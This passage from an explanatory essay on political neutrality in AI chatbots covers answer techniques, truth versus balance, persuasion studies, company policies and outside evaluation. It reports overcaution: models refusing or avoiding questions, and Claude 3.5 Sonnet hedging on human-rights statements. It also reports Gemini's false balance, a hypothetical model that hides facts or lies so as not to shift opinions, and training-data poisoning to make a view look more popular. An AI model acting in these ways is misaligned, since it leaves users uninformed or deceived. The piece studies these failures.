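In one example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what percentage of the overall budget should go to K-12 education (American schooling from about age 5 to 18). The table shows an answer for each of the four single-answer techniques, but only the avoidance answer is theirs.

| Technique | Possible answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't discuss government budgets." | The user learns nothing |
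| Avoidance | "K-12 education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18." | True, but beside the point |
| Reasonable pluralism (presenting all reasonable views) | The arguments for spending more, spending less and keeping the current share | Long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency (labelling an answer's bias) | "About 35%. This answer puts public services ahead of lower taxes." | The answer is still one-sided |

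Refusing to answer is even-handed only if the model refuses both sides. Refusals can also keep people from information they need, such as the legal rights of a minority group. A less obvious problem arises when the model avoids a question by stating a fact, because a reader may take the fact as a recommendation. For example, a model asked how much of a budget should go to schools might reply only that they currently receive 30%.

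Presenting all reasonable views comes close to the balanced response that did well with both sides in the PARETO study. The difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable, because Rawls deliberately left the term vague. An answer to the school question might leave out the view that public schooling should end altogether, and people who hold that view would then have grounds to call the answer biased. Labelling an answer's slant lets the model answer directly and lets the user take the slant into account. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still influence people who know about its bias.

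From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, critics say that stations avoided such issues for fear of having to give everyone airtime. A chatbot company that faced penalties for imbalance might similarly have its model avoid politics.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques several models of 2024 and early 2025 used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21%. On statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. A model that is cautious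 about politics can therefore be just as cautious about questions that many people consider settled. (GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a check by two people on a small sample found only 75% agreement, so its good results deserve some caution.)

### Techniques that go beyond a single answer

A developer who aims for uniform neutrality, giving everyone roughly the same answer, still has to decide what that answer should be. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Research by Emillie de Keulenaar found that models' answers about which country it belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. It seems obvious that people asking in either language should get the same answer, but they would probably disagree about which one.

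Reflective neutrality is a form of personalisation that matches the answer to the user's politics. Fisher and colleagues named it after the way therapists repeat a patient's thought back to them. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot might also supply new arguments for the user's view.

With system transparency, a company discloses its model's overall lean and where it may come from. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list economic and social leanings separately. It would also describe the training data and the people who rated and tested the model. Different countries and languages would need different labels.

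The last technique, neutrality through diversity, relies on competition between systems with different slants, like the "marketplace of ideas" associated with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Fisher and colleagues think this market doesn't exist yet, because most models lean liberal and users rarely know how each one leans.

A company with one general model can't create that diversity alone, and if the model mirrors each user's views, it no longer has one default response. But the company can give everyone the same answer and publish how the model's answers tend to lean.

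A developer could use a decision tree to choose among the single-answer techniques. Fisher and colleagues say this works for a simple question such as "Where can I vote?" but less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people would disagree about how to classify it.

### When balance conflicts with truth

How a model should answer depends on whether a question is about facts, values or both. How much a state spends on schools is a question of fact, and a model should give the figure. Whether better schools matter more than lower taxes is a question of value, and a model can set out the main positions. Whether the state should spend more on schools involves both, because it depends on how much extra money improves results and how much the improvement is worth. A model could report what studies have found about the effect on results, including their uncertainty, and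 present several views on how much the improvement is worth.

Other mixed questions are harder to divide. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and regenerated the reply until he had three different ones. The first concluded that it was not, the second that the evidence suggested it might be, and the third gave arguments on both sides. The answer depends on what happened, the intentions behind it and how to read the legal definition of genocide, and people's sympathies can affect their view of all three. Stray thinks the third reply was probably the best default.

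A model can also give what critics call false balance, presenting a question as disputed when people largely agree. Gemini did this when it left it to each individual to decide whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Comparing harms involves values, so the question isn't purely factual, but hardly anyone thinks the memes did more harm. Google quickly fixed the problem, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*. A survey of Musk's admirers and critics would probably have caught it too, because neither group was likely to approve of the answer.

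Truth and neutrality conflict more seriously when a large group rejects a well-supported claim. Suppose strong evidence shows that a vaccine is safe, but half of one political side doubts it. If a model says plainly that the vaccine is safe, 45% of that side and 90% of the other might approve. If it gives a vague answer about "concerns on both sides", 60% of each side might approve. A developer who looked only for equal approval would choose the vague answer and mislead both groups.

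Hall proposes that a model present trade-offs and uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He concedes that it is enormously difficult to decide which questions the evidence has settled.

### Who decides that a question is settled?

A developer could aim to follow expert consensus. Specialists have studied the evidence and can correct one another. Most users have not studied it, and companies have commercial reasons to please users. GLAAD relied on this standard when it objected to Llama 4's answer on conversion therapy. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that treated them all equally might have to include misinformation.

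But experts can be partial too. They choose which questions to study, may share a political outlook, and sometimes present a policy preference as if it followed from the data. Hall wants outside bodies to check AI companies, but he doesn't want an expert "monoculture" to decide what counts as evidence. Anthropic instructs Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. This helps Claude avoid repeating an institution's mistakes, but it relies more on the judgement of a model that may have been biased by its training.

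The objection that experts' politics may bias them is weaker for narrow factual claims than for recommendations. Specialists can test whether a vaccine causes a particular disease, and their politics would have to distort many independent studies to change the result. A developer could follow expert consensus on that question, explain how strong the consensus is, and present several views on whether the vaccine should be compulsory.

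Stray thinks the attention a model gives a fringe view should depend on the context. He thinks it would be tiresome for a model to qualify every mention of a round Earth. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, the model should include the best arguments for that view alongside those for a round Earth, in the hope that the user finds the round-Earth arguments more convincing. If an important policy depended on the Earth's shape, perhaps everyone should see both sets of arguments.

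Stray holds that a position should be included if many people hold it or if it affects many people. He acknowledges that someone could exploit this rule by planting material in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is. The rule is also not uniformly neutral, since a flat-Earther and an astronomer could get different answers to the same question.

### When a fair-looking answer changes minds

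A developer could sort questions well, win approval from both sides and still push readers in one direction. Readers can object to an omission only if they notice it, and on an unfamiliar subject, readers on either side may not know what is missing.

In early 2024, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people discuss politics with several language models. They asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but did not ask them to persuade anyone. According to Stray, people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. He points out that two points is more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that November, although by then Trump's opponent was Kamala Harris. The experiment is weaker evidence about default responses because the models were told to share their thoughts. It also measured how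 people said they would vote rather than how they voted.

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested plain factual summaries. In it, 1,912 participants read about the five-day Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests led by the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia. They read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the matching Wikipedia entries. Other participants read summaries GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant.

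People who read the default summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia. The difference was small, roughly that between leaning moderate and leaning somewhat liberal. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers of every political ideology to the left, while the conservative ones had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives.

The experiment shows that a summary can shift opinions even when its facts are accurate and nobody asked for it to be persuasive. It can't show which text was neutral, because Wikipedia was the reference point. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, said that the effects could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Testing that would require following the same readers over time.

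A developer could try to train a model that doesn't change anyone's mind, by measuring voting intentions before and after conversations and adjusting the model until the average shift was zero. Stray argues that such a model would resist every change of mind, including those that good evidence should cause, and might hide facts or lie to prevent them. He compares this to a known problem in robotics, in which a robot trained to avoid changing its surroundings may also try to stop people from changing them.

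Stray thinks good arguments should be allowed to persuade, so a shift towards Biden doesn't by itself prove bias. It matters whether people shifted because they heard better arguments or because the model left out something important. The two sides may disagree about which arguments are better, but researchers can at least test for omissions by adding the missing facts, or the other side's best case, to a summary and checking whether its readers still shift as far. If they do, the omission probably didn't cause the shift.

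### What the companies have written

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The table compares the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
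|---|---|---|
| Contested moral and political questions | Give context and several views, usually without taking a stance | Give balanced information and generally no unsolicited political opinions |
| Factual questions | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support | Be accurate and complete, even on politically sensitive topics |
| Requests to argue for one side | Generally do so | Make the best case for most viewpoints |
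| Evasive answers | No "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists | No deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy |
| Developers who build products on the model | May give it a political stance | May turn off balance, for example for debate practice |

Both policies leave room for judgement. OpenAI's policy is that a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the two when they conflict. If 45% of the public holds a view that few studies support, its popularity would justify almost half the answer, while its evidence might justify a sentence.

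OpenAI also says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself an agenda because it supports the status quo, so on this view refusal can't be a general way to be neutral. OpenAI wants a model to take a clear position on some moral questions, such as by saying that genocide and slavery are wrong. In one of its examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, and the approved answer is "Yes". In his order against "woke AI", President Trump had criticised a model that gave the opposite answer to a very similar question.

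Anthropic wants people on all sides of politics to "rightly" trust Claude's fairness, which implies that their approval alone isn't enough. Claude should generally be as reticent about its political opinions as professionals who deal with the public, but Anthropic calls it "epistemic cowardice" to be vague just to placate people. So Claude can decline to say whom it would vote for, but it shouldn't be vague about a fact because one party dislikes it.

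Anthropic has also trained its models on character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. That may be impossible when a fact has become associated with one party, because stating it accurately may alone make readers think the model has taken a side.

These rules are mostly defaults. For example, a developer can instruct an OpenAI model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where it forbids third parties from introducing biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

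Google says Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate, and Musk has vowed to make Grok "politically neutral". Both statements set a goal but leave open what the model should do when truth and balance conflict. xAI's system prompts have been more specific. The July 2025 instruction about politically incorrect claims put evidence ahead of avoiding offence, but xAI removed it after Grok's antisemitic posts.

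A written policy also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Most of GPT-5.5's 30-word answers to The Washington Post argued only for the left, even though OpenAI's rules already called for balance.

### The case for outside evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use their own models to grade their tests of political bias, and these graders may miss biases they share with the models being tested. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that people are unlikely to trust a company that grades itself, even if its grades are accurate.

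Outside evaluators would need a reference point too, and they could replace the company's judgement with their own. Hall proposes that they check whether a company is open about its choices and describes its model accurately, without dictating how it resolves difficult questions. Suppose a company announces that its model treats the human causes of climate change as settled and a carbon tax as open to debate. An evaluator could ask the model hundreds of questions to see whether it keeps to that distinction, without having to decide whether the distinction is right.

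Hall wants companies to publish an account of when a model stays neutral by default, when it states a conclusion, and how it handles uncertainty. Outsiders could then test how well the model distinguishes questions of evidence from questions of value. They could also survey people on both sides, or repeat the Yale experiment to see whether an answer that readers consider fair still changes their opinions.

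Anthropic made some of this easier by publishing its test questions and grading instructions, and it acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. But outsiders who rerun a company's test also adopt its reference point. Several evaluators with different politics would be more likely to notice what the test leaves out. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) also calls for research into which of the eight techniques users value, because a developer could follow its chosen technique consistently even if few users want it.
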